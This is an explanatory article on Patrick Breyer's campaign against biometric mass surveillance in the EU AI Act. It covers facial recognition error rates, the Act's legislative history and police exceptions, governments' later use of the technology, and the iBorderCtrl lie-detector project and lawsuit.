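# Patrick Breyer's campaign against biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

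## Who Patrick Breyer is and why he opposes AI surveillance

Patrick Breyer (born 1977) is a German jurist and Pirate Party politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024. He campaigned there for a complete ban on identifying people by their faces in public places. He opposed the final AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, because it allowed exceptions to such a ban.

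Breyer had focused on state surveillance since university. His 2004 doctoral thesis at Goethe University Frankfurt was about data retention laws, which require phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications in case the police later want them. He became a judge in the northern state of Schleswig-Holstein that year, helped found the German Pirate Party in 2006, and sat in the state parliament from 2012 to 2017.

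He also went to court often, and helped organise a successful mass lawsuit against German data retention. In 2012, ruling on his complaint, the Federal Constitutional Court partly struck down the rules on government access to phone subscribers' data, and in 2020 it upheld his challenge to the revised rules. He sued the German state for logging the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) of visitors to government websites. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that even IP addresses that change are personal data if the site's operator can have them traced to a subscriber. He lost a case about compulsory identification for prepaid SIM cards.

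In the European Parliament, Breyer joined Greens/EFA, an alliance of green and regionalist parties, and sat on the civil liberties committee. By October 2021 he was coordinating the group's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance (Statewatch, 2021). He did not stand for re-election in 2024.

Breyer opposes both data retention and face recognition largely because they collect data on everybody to find a few people.

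### How the cameras find someone

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. In facial recognition, for example, a camera films a street, and software turns each face into a set of measurements. It compares these with the measurements of every face on a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the operators choose the threshold above which the system raises an alert. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted people.

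Real-time identification identifies people as they walk past the camera. Retrospective identification, which the AI Act calls "post", searches recorded material later. The political fight has mostly been about the real-time kind. Francesco Ragazzi of Leiden University, who wrote Greens/EFA's *Biometric & Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States* (2021), thinks the distinction doesn't matter for people's rights. He told ActuIA that later searches can do more harm because the police can combine data from more sources.

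Breyer uses the term "biometric mass surveillance" for scanning the faces, bodies or behaviour of everyone in a public place, whether or not they are suspected of anything. The AI Act does not define the term.

### The argument

On 13 June 2023, the day before the Parliament voted on its negotiating position on the AI Act, Breyer gave a short speech that he published as *Artificial intelligence*. He condensed his argument, so two of the steps below need filling in from his earlier statements.

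1. To find one person, the cameras must scan everyone, because the software cannot tell whose face is on the list until it has measured it. In a 2021 conversation with Ella Jakubowska of the digital rights network EDRi, *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU*, Breyer said this makes people "walking barcodes".
2. Exceptions become permanent. Judges' orders are out for thousands of people at any time, so a rule that allows cameras only for finding wanted people always has someone to look for. He called the exceptions "window dressing".
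3. False alarms fall on innocent people.
4. The errors discriminate. Developers trained the software mostly on pictures of white men, he told Jakubowska, so it misidentifies darker-skinned people more often, women above all. Police also point it at communities they already watch closely.
5. People who know that cameras are watching them stop protesting and stop being different. His example was Belgrade, where he had heard of citizens staying away from demonstrations for fear of ending up in a police database.
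6. Whatever today's government builds, the next one inherits. He called the technology "an unprecedented weapon of oppression" in the hands of authoritarian governments "of the present and the future".

Only the points about false alarms and discrimination depend on how often the software misidentifies people, and they are also the easiest to check.

### Are 99% of the alarms false?

A week before the speech, in a statement titled *AI Act* (2023), Breyer spoke of "false alarm rates as high as 99%". Whether that is plausible depends on which rate he meant. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly flags. The false alarm share is the share of all alerts that are wrong, which can be very high even when the false positive rate is low.

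Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the system detects 80% of those. That makes 8 correct alerts. If the system also flags 0.1% of everybody else, it raises about 100 false alerts, and about 93% of all alerts are false, although it left 99.9% of the innocent passers-by alone. Now cut the false positive rate to 0.001%. About one false alert remains beside the 8 correct ones, and the false alarm share drops to about 11%. With N passers-by, W of them wanted, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f:

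false alarm share = f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + dW]

heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* concludes from this kind of arithmetic that the problem can hardly be corrected. That goes too far. The formula fixes how the quantities hang together, but engineers can still lower f, and the police decide how many people go on the list.

Breyer's 99% figure comes from a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station. In early 2021, in his press release *Reclaim Your Face*, he wrote that 99 of every 100 people reported there as "hits" were innocent, which describes the share of alarms that were false. The wording later changed to "error rates of up to 99%" in Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance* (October 2021) and Breyer's *Biometric mass surveillance* (early 2022). In the June 2023 speech it became "up to 99% of citizens have been falsely reported as suspects",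 which is wrong because no test has flagged anything close to 99% of the public.

The German Federal Police tested facial recognition at Berlin Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018, using three commercial systems and a database of volunteers, 312 of them in the first phase. The Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018) gives the results, which the government provided in answer to questions from Left party members. On the days that the police checked, the systems produced 4,397 false hits among about 930,000 people in the first half-year, and 6,760 among about 2.01 million in the second. The questioners, citing the police's final report, put the checked first-phase records at roughly 6,000 hits and 4,500 false hits, which would mean that less than half the alerts were false.

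The 99% figure most likely comes from an extrapolation. In the first phase, the false positive rate was 0.67% when the three systems were linked so that any one of them could raise an alert. The questioners applied that rate to 90,000 travellers a day and got about 600 false alerts daily. If the cameras also correctly spotted six wanted people a day, 600 of 606 alerts, or 99%, would be false. Six is a guess, though not an absurd one for a big station, and Breyer's release gave no calculation.

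In the second phase of the same trial, the police tried a setting in which the linked systems had to agree before an alert went out. The false positive rate fell to 0.00018%, or about one false alert every six days for the same 90,000 travellers, but the detection rate was only about two thirds. The questioners also doubted the second phase as a whole, because its reference pictures came from the station's own cameras, which may have made matching easier.

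The government answered worries about false hits by saying that an officer would compare the two pictures and dismiss the error, with no consequences for the traveller. When asked how well officers had done this, it replied that the Südkreuz trial had not tested it.

### What London's figures show

The Südkreuz trial is now dated, and much better evidence comes from the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, which routinely uses live facial recognition. The Met's early record would have supported Breyer's argument. In 2019, Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* reported a study in which four in five alerts were false.

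By 2025 this had changed. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), by the Metropolitan Police, reports that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces, gave 10 false alerts and led to 962 arrests. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, puts the total number of alerts at 2,077, so about one in 200 was false. The force's running log for this year, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), shows no false alerts in the first four deployments, all in January.

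| Operation | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alarm share | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 962 |
| Met, first four logged deployments of 2026 | about 61,000 | 33 | 0 | 0% | 15 |
| British Transport Police, London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The last row comes from a trial by the railway police, whose interim results the campaign group Big Brother Watch published in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The trial's false positive rate, about one in 330,000, is almost the same as the Met's. Yet its false alarm share was 100%, because the cameras raised one false alert and recognised nobody on the list. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had cost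 £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrest that came directly from the technology. A 100% false alarm share can therefore mean one mistaken alert in several months, which makes it a nearly useless measure of harm to the public, though it is some indication of value for money.

The Met's numbers are imperfect because the force counts its own errors and its log of alerts omits wanted people whom the system failed to recognise. A correct alert is also not always useful. Of the 33 correct alerts in those January deployments, 14 led to no action. But the force would have to miscount enormously for the true rate to be near 99% rather than 0.5%. Breyer's figure is wrong as a description of current police systems, and so is his June 2023 statement that they are too unreliable "to be of any use".

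The evidence on discrimination is less favourable to the police. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved black people. The Met responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the system is biased. The force also points to tests by the National Physical Laboratory, which found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses.

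Other users have been less careful. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. According to the same article, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition against shoplifting from 2012 to 2020, and bad matches led to confrontations with customers and the search of an 11-year-old girl. In London, by contrast, officers stopped six of the 10 people wrongly flagged, spoke to each for under five minutes and arrested none.

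### Terrorism

Breyer said in the speech that "not a single terrorist has been found with biometric mass surveillance" and not a single attack prevented. Nobody can prove this, and police forces may keep successes secret. But when the Met, which has every reason to publicize its successes, announced its 962 arrests, it cited rape, stalking, domestic abuse and breaches of court orders, and named no terrorism case. Supporters who do cite terrorism tend to argue hypothetically. Ken Marsh, chair of the Met's staff association, said in 2019 that the technology could potentially have prevented the 2017 London Bridge attack. The German government wrote that the technology could help in a manhunt after a recent attack or when one is imminent.

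One case weakens the claim without strictly contradicting it. Kolain (2025), in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*, describes how journalists ran the wanted picture of Daniela Klette, an alleged left-wing terrorist in hiding for decades, through the face search engine PimEyes in late 2023. They found her in photos of a Berlin capoeira group, and the police arrested her some weeks later. The case shows that face recognition can find a terrorism suspect, but it came after Breyer's speech and involved searching pictures already on the internet rather than scanning a crowd with a camera.

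Terrorists are hard to detect with live cameras because they are so rare. If one terrorist were among the Met's three million faces and the cameras caught him, 10 of the 11 alerts, or about 91%, would still be false. A watchlist of only terrorists would be much shorter and should produce fewer false matches, so the real share would probably be lower. Either way, officers can check eleven alerts a year. The bigger difficulty is that cameras can only find attackers whom the police already know and have put on the list.

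### What is left if the cameras are accurate

Most of the argument would hold even if the system were perfect, because it would still measure every face. The Met made 962 arrests from three million scans, which is more than 3,000 people scanned per arrest. The force immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, which limits the intrusion considerably but does not change who is scanned.

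The point about exceptions also holds up well. In January 2026, the Met's watchlists for deployments with the stated purpose "crime hotspot" had about 16,800 people on them. With a list like that, the police have someone to look for every day. Britain is outside the EU and not bound by the AI Act, so the results of London's permissive rules don't show what narrow ones would lead to.

Greater accuracy strengthens the objection that a future government could abuse the cameras. A camera that is wrong once in 200 alerts is a good tool for tracking dissidents, unlike one that is wrong four times in five. But the same objection applies to population registers and phone records, and a government bent on repression could repeal a ban and buy the cameras. A ban would still delay the cameras and force a public fight before they went up.

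The claim about protest is the least tested of the six. Breyer offers anecdotal reports from Serbia. The Met cites support from 80% to 85% of Londoners, but a minority could still be staying away from protests.

Breyer makes these objections because he sees the state's power over its citizens as the main concern in AI governance. He thinks procedural safeguards count for little because the authorities he distrusts would run them. In June 2023, he wrote that requiring a court order is "a mere formality, a smokescreen for mass surveillance". He therefore wants the technology banned rather than supervised, and he regularly cites China as an example of where this surveillance leads.

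The police argument for live facial recognition starts with the victims of crime. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues that the cameras have led to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls, and that trained officers review every alert. In the judicial review, the court found that the Met's policy was compatible with human rights law and that its safeguards were clear and effective. The ruling directly counters Breyer's view that safeguards are cosmetic, at least under British law.

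Kolain, a legal scholar who also works for a digital rights organisation, takes a position between the two. He criticises Germany's 2024 "security package", a set of laws drafted hastily after a terrorist attack in Solingen, because its draft rules on biometric internet searches barely described how the technology would work. He proposes that police, developers and supervisory authorities build such tools together in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under official oversight, and write the legal limits at the same time. His proposal covers police AI in general and is not an endorsement of live cameras in the street, but it depends on effective oversight, which Breyer doubts is possible.

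Campaigners reply that the safeguards don't address the harm, which they see as the loss of anonymity in public, because reviewing alerts doesn't restore it. In AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, 53 organisations asked for a ban, with no exceptions, on real-time and retrospective identification in public places by companies and the state.

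Much of this depends on whether limited use stays limited. Breyer told Jakubowska in 2021 that exceptional use "soon becomes the norm". The Met has since tested fixed face recognition cameras on street furniture in Croydon, switched on only while officers are present, and in June 2026 it announced plans to bring the technology to crime hotspots across the West End. In November, 100 Met officers began a trial of handheld face recognition on London's streets, as Big Brother Watch (2026) noted in protest.

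## The attempt to ban facial recognition in public spaces

The campaign's first big win was a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law, which the European Parliament passed in October 2021. Breyer negotiated the text for the Greens/EFA group as its shadow rapporteur. Paragraph 31 asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to ban any police use of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces". Patrick Breyer's *Historic moment* reports that opponents tried to delete the request and lost by 403 votes to 259, with 30 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021) reports that the whole resolution passed by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions.

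Breyer considers any camera that uses facial recognition to look for a suspect to be mass surveillance, but the wording was loose enough that a member who disagreed could also vote for it in good conscience. Such a member might think, for example, that using a camera to look for one kidnapper was not "mass surveillance".

### From the Commission's draft to Parliament's ban

The Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned the police from identifying people in public in real time, except to find victims of crime such as missing children, to avert terrorist attacks and certain threats to life, or to find suspects. The last exception applied to the 32 kinds of offence on the EU's list for arrest warrants, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The draft allowed retrospective identification as a "high-risk" use, with duties such as logging and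 human oversight.

Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists ten amendments to this draft under his name. Nine change recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and the tenth concerns a definition. They delete the three exceptions and state that remote biometric identification should be prohibited. They also extend the ban to recorded footage, described in the amendments as a "surveillance time machine" because the police could use it to trace somebody's movements and contacts far into the past. This is a good argument, because a live camera can only pick out people who are on the watchlist that day, while the police can search an archive for someone who was of no interest when filmed.

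Members often sign amendments together, and Parltrack's list does not show co-signatories, so the wording may not be Breyer's alone. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, negotiated the AI Act for the group instead of Breyer, as its shadow rapporteur on the civil liberties committee. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* describes how the Reclaim Your Face coalition of 76 organisations lobbied members for the same ban.

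A majority in the European Parliament came to support a ban in September 2022, when the liberal group Renew joined the Greens and the Socialists. Renew's lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, had opposed a ban earlier that year, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. In May 2023, Parliament's two lead committees backed the biometric bans by 57 to 36, with 10 abstentions. Breyer called it a "historic breakthrough", according to Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote*.

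Before the full Parliament voted, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to restore exceptions that would let police use live facial recognition in emergencies such as terrorist attacks and child abductions. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, told The European Conservative that the police needed these provisions to be effective (*Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act*). Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian socialist who had steered the 2021 resolution, accused the EPP of backtracking on civil liberties. The amendments failed, and on 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

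In *Historic vote* (2023), Breyer called the ban on live facial recognition "a historic success for the civil rights movement". Parliament had still adopted less than the amendments under his name proposed. According to Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023), Parliament would have let the police search recorded footage to prosecute serious crimes with a court's approval. Parliament also rejected a ban on behaviour detection. Breyer therefore overstated what Parliament had adopted when he wrote in 2024 that it had aimed for a "comprehensive ban".

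### The deal with the governments

The trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, the national governments and the Commission, began on the evening of the vote. It ended in December 2023 with a 38-hour session over three days, and Parliament gave up the full ban.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for Renew, blamed "massive headwind from the member states". She told Reuters (2023) that only the German government had called for a ban and that the others wanted to use the technology with as little regulation as possible. She still said the negotiators had "succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who worked on the act, also defended the result, saying the negotiators had restricted these systems after "a huge battle".

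Hahn was less content by January 2024, when Table.Media reported that she found it "unspeakable" how far the written text departed from the deal on crucial points, and that her party objected most to the part on biometric recognition. Breyer complained about the same text in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. He pointed out that Parliament had publicly announced that searches of recorded footage would be limited to serious crimes, and that this limit had since disappeared.

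The two lead committees approved the text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Pirates opposed it, although *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* credits the law with banning social scoring and tightening the rules for software that watches students during exams.

On 13 March 2024 the full Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) show that Breyer voted against, together with the three Czech Pirates, Marcel Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa. Lenaers voted for the Act and Hahn abstained. Breyer's own group, Greens/EFA, split 58 to 6 in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and welcomed a "historic step towards ethical AI governance" in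 its press release. Nearly half of the votes against came from The Left.

### What the police may do under the Act

The final law is much closer to the Commission's draft than to Parliament's position.

| Use in public places | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, real time | Ban with three exceptions | Ban | Ban with three narrower exceptions |
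| Police, retrospective | Legal, with high-risk duties | Ban, except for serious crimes with a court's approval | Legal for any criminal offence, with some limits |
| Companies, real time | Data protection law and high-risk duties | Ban | Data protection law and high-risk duties |

For real-time identification by the police, Article 5 (*Prohibited AI practices*) sets several conditions, and the police must meet all of them.

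1. A national law must allow the use. Each country decides whether to adopt all of the exceptions, some or none, and it may impose stricter rules than the Act.
2. The use must be strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The police may search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. And they may look for a suspect in an offence that appears in Annex II of the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.
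3. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
4. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* explains. It may approve only the period, area and people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the copy of the recital published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.
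5. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally on the strength of a match alone.

Annex II, which INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* summarises, lists 16 kinds of offence, half as many as the Commission's draft. They include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. Parliament's negotiators therefore won something between June and December, though far less than they asked for.

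The rules for searching recorded footage, set out in paragraph 10 of the European Commission's *Article 26*, are weaker. When the police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they have 48 hours to request approval from a court or an administrative authority. But they need no approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption seems to cover one of the most obvious uses of the technology, identifying an unknown offender from a security camera image.

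The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of a crime or a missing person. The police must document each search and report on their searches every year. Countries may pass stricter laws.

### Breyer's criticisms against the text

Breyer claimed that the Act "opens the door to permanent facial surveillance in real time". He reasoned that because more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, a government could always justify scanning any public place. He gave no source for the number.

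If that figure is right, about one in 75,000 of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants is wanted. If wanted people moved around like everyone else, a station with 90,000 travellers a day, such as Berlin Südkreuz, would see about one of them daily. Fugitives presumably avoid big stations, so the real number is probably lower. But the police would plausibly have someone to look for there most weeks, and to that extent Breyer is right.

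The conclusion still doesn't follow from the text. A warrant for someone who could be anywhere in Europe does not make it strictly necessary to scan one particular station, let alone permanently. A court that approved this would be ignoring the limits on time and place. But Article 5 caps neither the number of approvals nor the length of a watchlist, so a police force could obtain one lawful order after another for the same busy square, and the result might closely resemble permanent scanning. This depends on how strictly the courts interpret "strictly necessary", and Breyer, a former judge, has little confidence that they will be strict.

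His complaint about petty offences is much stronger. He warned that cities could use recorded footage to drive out homeless people for trespassing, or to prosecute graffiti sprayers for damaging property. Article 26(10) refers only to "a criminal offence" and sets no minimum sentence. If trespassing or graffiti is a crime in a country, the Act doesn't stop the police there from running the footage through facial recognition. He could have added that the Act requires no approval for a first identification. Other law still applies, in particular the EU's 2016 directive on police data, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. A court might find that a search for a graffiti sprayer fails that test. But Parliament had wanted a clear rule limiting these searches to serious crimes, and failed to get it.

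### Does the Act legalise facial recognition?

In *Pirates: AI Act fails to protect citizens' rights*, published on the day of the final vote, Breyer called the Act "an instruction manual for governments to roll out biometric mass surveillance". Kolaja said it "explicitly legalises" biometric surveillance cameras.

Kolaja's statement is legally wrong, because the Act gives the police no power to use live facial recognition. The Commission's draft stated that the regulation was not meant to be the legal basis for processing personal data under the police directive, and the final recitals repeat this. The ban has no exceptions in a country that doesn't pass its own law allowing them. Before the Act, EU law contained no specific ban on live facial recognition, and a government could authorise it for less serious crimes than those listed in Annex II, provided it respected data protection and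 fundamental rights.

Hahn and van Sparrentak are right that the Act places new limits on governments. Breyer compares it with the ban that Parliament had adopted nine months earlier, and by that standard it is a retreat. Hahn's claim to have prevented biometric mass surveillance depends on what the term means. The Act does prohibit the police from scanning everyone all the time without a specific reason. But Breyer uses the term for any scan of a whole crowd, and the Act permits such scans.

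Breyer's phrase "instruction manual" is more a prediction about politics than a reading of the law. He had already made that prediction in June 2023, when he wrote that governments use such exceptions to "legitimise new mass surveillance laws". A minister who wants facial recognition cameras can now tell a sceptical parliament that EU law specifically provides for this use. The prediction seems plausible, and what governments have done since offers some evidence.

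### What governments have done since 2025

The bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on how to interpret them. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator.

The rules on recorded footage are taking longer because they belong to the high-risk part of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying this part to 2 December 2027, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide*. Parliament and the governments adopted the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in June 2026. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also adds bans to Article 5, but these concern AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material.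 On the proposed timetable, the police can search recorded faces without the modest limits of Article 26(10) until December 2027.

In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's government passed a law that banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Breyer had named Hungary a year earlier as an illiberal government that the Act would not restrain. The Act already prohibited the police from scanning the marchers live for that purpose, because attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence. But Article 26(10), which covers searching photographs of the march afterwards, did not yet apply. The case supports Breyer's warning about abuse and his worry about recorded footage. It is a poor example of the Act as an instruction manual, because the Hungarian rules went beyond its exceptions for live cameras.

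Hungary has since changed its government. A photograph in Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) shows Budapest Pride marching on 27 June 2026. In October, parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the Orbán-era child protection law, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). The old government had used that law to outlaw Pride events (Arcuri, *Hungary scraps Viktor Orban's anti-LGBTQ+ laws*, 2026). Removing the grounds for banning a march does not by itself stop the police from having the search software.

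Germany fits Breyer's forecast better. Frankfurt's police started live facial recognition in the summer of 2025, and *Einer Demokratie unwürdig* (Schwarzbeck, 2026) describes how quickly such systems have moved from experiment to policy. In July 2026 the governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD, proposed letting the federal police compare live camera images with biometric data. *Bundespolizei soll biometrische Gesichtserkennung erhalten* (2026) reported the amendment days before the Bundestag voted for it on 10 July. The federal police guard Germany's railway stations, so such a law could bring live facial recognition back to places like Südkreuz. After a mishap with the July vote, the Bundestag voted again on 25 September, this time with an absolute majority of its members, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

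Germany's government was, by Hahn's account, the only one to ask for a ban in 2023. One of Breyer's allies said at the time that it did so because its coalition agreement required it, according to Breyer's website. The AI Act allowed Germany to keep its streets free of live facial recognition, but a new coalition decided against this within three years of the deal on the Act.

State governments are moving in the same direction. In *KI für alle*, Jennissen (2026) describes a wave of new federal and state police laws built around AI. Baden-Württemberg's interior minister, Manuel Hagel, wants to use remote biometric identification to guard against terrorism, one of the purposes Article 5 allows. The state's data protection officer, Tobias Keber, warned that errors have serious consequences, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Vorstoß des Innenministers*.

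Italy followed, switching on a real-time facial recognition system by 1 October. The government and opposition had argued in July about facial recognition under the AI Act, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency is monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

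Breyer was right that governments would use the exceptions, and they did so within three years. It is harder to show that the Act caused this, because German politicians had wanted live facial recognition since at least the Südkreuz trial of 2017 and could have passed a broader law without the Act. None of these cases yet amounts to the permanent scanning of public spaces that he warned of.

Days before the July vote, the German interior ministry also published a bill that would give the domestic intelligence service access to surveillance cameras, according to Schwarzbeck. The AI Act exempts systems that a state uses exclusively for national security, so it is unclear how far Article 5 would protect people filmed by a police camera that the intelligence service can also access.

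## Lie detectors, behaviour detection, predictive policing and cross-border face searches

Breyer also campaigned against software meant to assess whether people are lying, behaving oddly or likely to commit a crime. His longest fight of this kind was over iBorderCtrl, a research project on border checks that ran from 2016 to 2019 and cost the EU about €4.5 million.

### How the lie detector worked

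Travellers from outside the EU would register online before their trip and answer an animated border guard's questions on webcam. At the border, people with a low risk score would pass quickly, and the rest would go to a human guard for further checks. *High-tech lie detector used at Europe borders face scrutiny* (Bacchi, 2021) reports that the project tested the system in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. Besides the lie detector, the system had parts that checked documents, matched faces and, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), analysed travellers' Twitter accounts.

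Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, used the developers' publications to reconstruct how the lie detector worked. The software cut the video into one-second segments and turned each into 38 numbers. Most of these described small changes in the face, such as a blink of the left eye or a reddening of the skin, and one recorded the person's gender. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, then rated each segment as truthful or deceptive. The score for each answer was the average of its segment ratings.

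The network learned from 32 volunteers who played roles. The "deceptive" ones received a false identity and packed a suitcase with a clear packet of soap powder that stood in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?". Twenty-two of the volunteers were men, and 22 were white Europeans.

The developers trained the network on 30 of the participants and tested it on the remaining two, one liar and one truth-teller. They did this nine times. The network's average accuracy was 73.67% for liars and 75.56% for truth-tellers, but its accuracy on the liar varied widely, from 100% in five rounds to 10% in another.

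When the developers tested the network on people whose videos were already in the training data, accuracy rose to about 95%. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik conclude that the network had very likely overfitted, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of these volunteers rather than general signs of lying. Overfitting is to be expected when a network has to learn 38 features from only 30 people.

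### Why scientists doubt it

The main problem is inferring a lie from a facial expression, and more volunteers would not fix it. The system is based on the assumptions that lying produces emotions, that these emotions show in the face, and that they look much the same in everybody. But an honest traveller may also be nervous in front of a border guard, and will also try hard to seem honest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik cite a 2003 review of 158 supposed signs of deception, which found most of them unreliable.

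The volunteers also had little to lose, unlike real drug smugglers. And the cameras may have been too slow. The briefest relevant facial expressions last a twenty-fifth of a second, so a camera that takes 30 pictures a second catches them in about one frame. Researchers in this field typically use cameras that take 200 pictures a second.

The developers thought that a large and diverse enough set of training videos might make the tool work for all kinds of travellers. Some researchers remain optimistic about AI lie detection. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) argues that AI can do this much better than human interviewers. It puts the accuracy of Silent Talker, the older system behind iBorderCtrl, at only 43% to 54%, no better than human judgement.

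Even at the accuracy its developers reported, the system would screen travellers poorly. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lied, it would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 232 honest people, so around 86% of its alerts would be false. At least one traveller in four would have to lie for half the alerts to be correct. Breyer's argument about false alarms is strong against this lie detector, which wrongly flags about one honest person in four, though it is out of date for London's police cameras.

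A traveller whom the computer flagged as possibly lying would only have faced questions from a guard, which is a much smaller harm than a wrongful arrest. But the guard would have known about the flag before asking the first question.

Nobody knows how the system performed outside the laboratory. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, a briefing on his lawsuit, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted that the project had not measured its error rate, or whether it was higher for some groups than for others. The parties also dispute who took part in the field tests. The research agency told the court that only border guards and project staff could take part, and Breyer submitted web pages to rebut this.

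### The lawsuit

In November 2018, before he entered the European Parliament, Breyer asked the Commission for the project's documents. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld most of them, and he sued on 15 March 2019. The case was about access to documents, and neither of the two courts that heard it ruled on whether lie detection at borders is legal.

EU law gives the public a wide right to see official documents. An agency may withhold a document if publishing it would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The judges therefore had to decide what was commercially sensitive, and then whether the public should see it anyway.

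Breyer won a good deal on the first point. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021), the judgment of 15 December 2021 in case T-158/19, assesses the documents one by one.

| Documents | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Papers on the project's authorisation | The agency had overlooked this part of the request and had to decide on it |
| Appointment of the ethics adviser | The agency had given no valid reason for withholding it |
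| Ethics reports, legal review, requirements analysis and system design | The agency had to release general passages, for example on the law, border procedures or existing technology, but not the project's own methods |
| Data collection devices and two communication plans | The agency had to release more than it had, but could still black out know-how and business strategy |
| Quality plan and four progress reports | The agency could withhold all of them |

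The agency had argued that publishing the ethics reports could damage the partners' reputations. The court replied that the fact that such a system raises ethical concerns is not a trade secret. But the protected passages included some that Breyer most wanted, such as the project's own analysis of false positives and of the risk of stigmatising people.

He lost on the second point. The court agreed that the public has an interest in debating whether such technology is desirable and whether taxpayers should fund it, but ruled against him because this debate could take place once the project had published its results, as EU funding rules require. It also reasoned that iBorderCtrl was only research and that Breyer had not claimed the tests had harmed anybody's rights. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* welcomed the court's recognition of the public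 interest in this debate.

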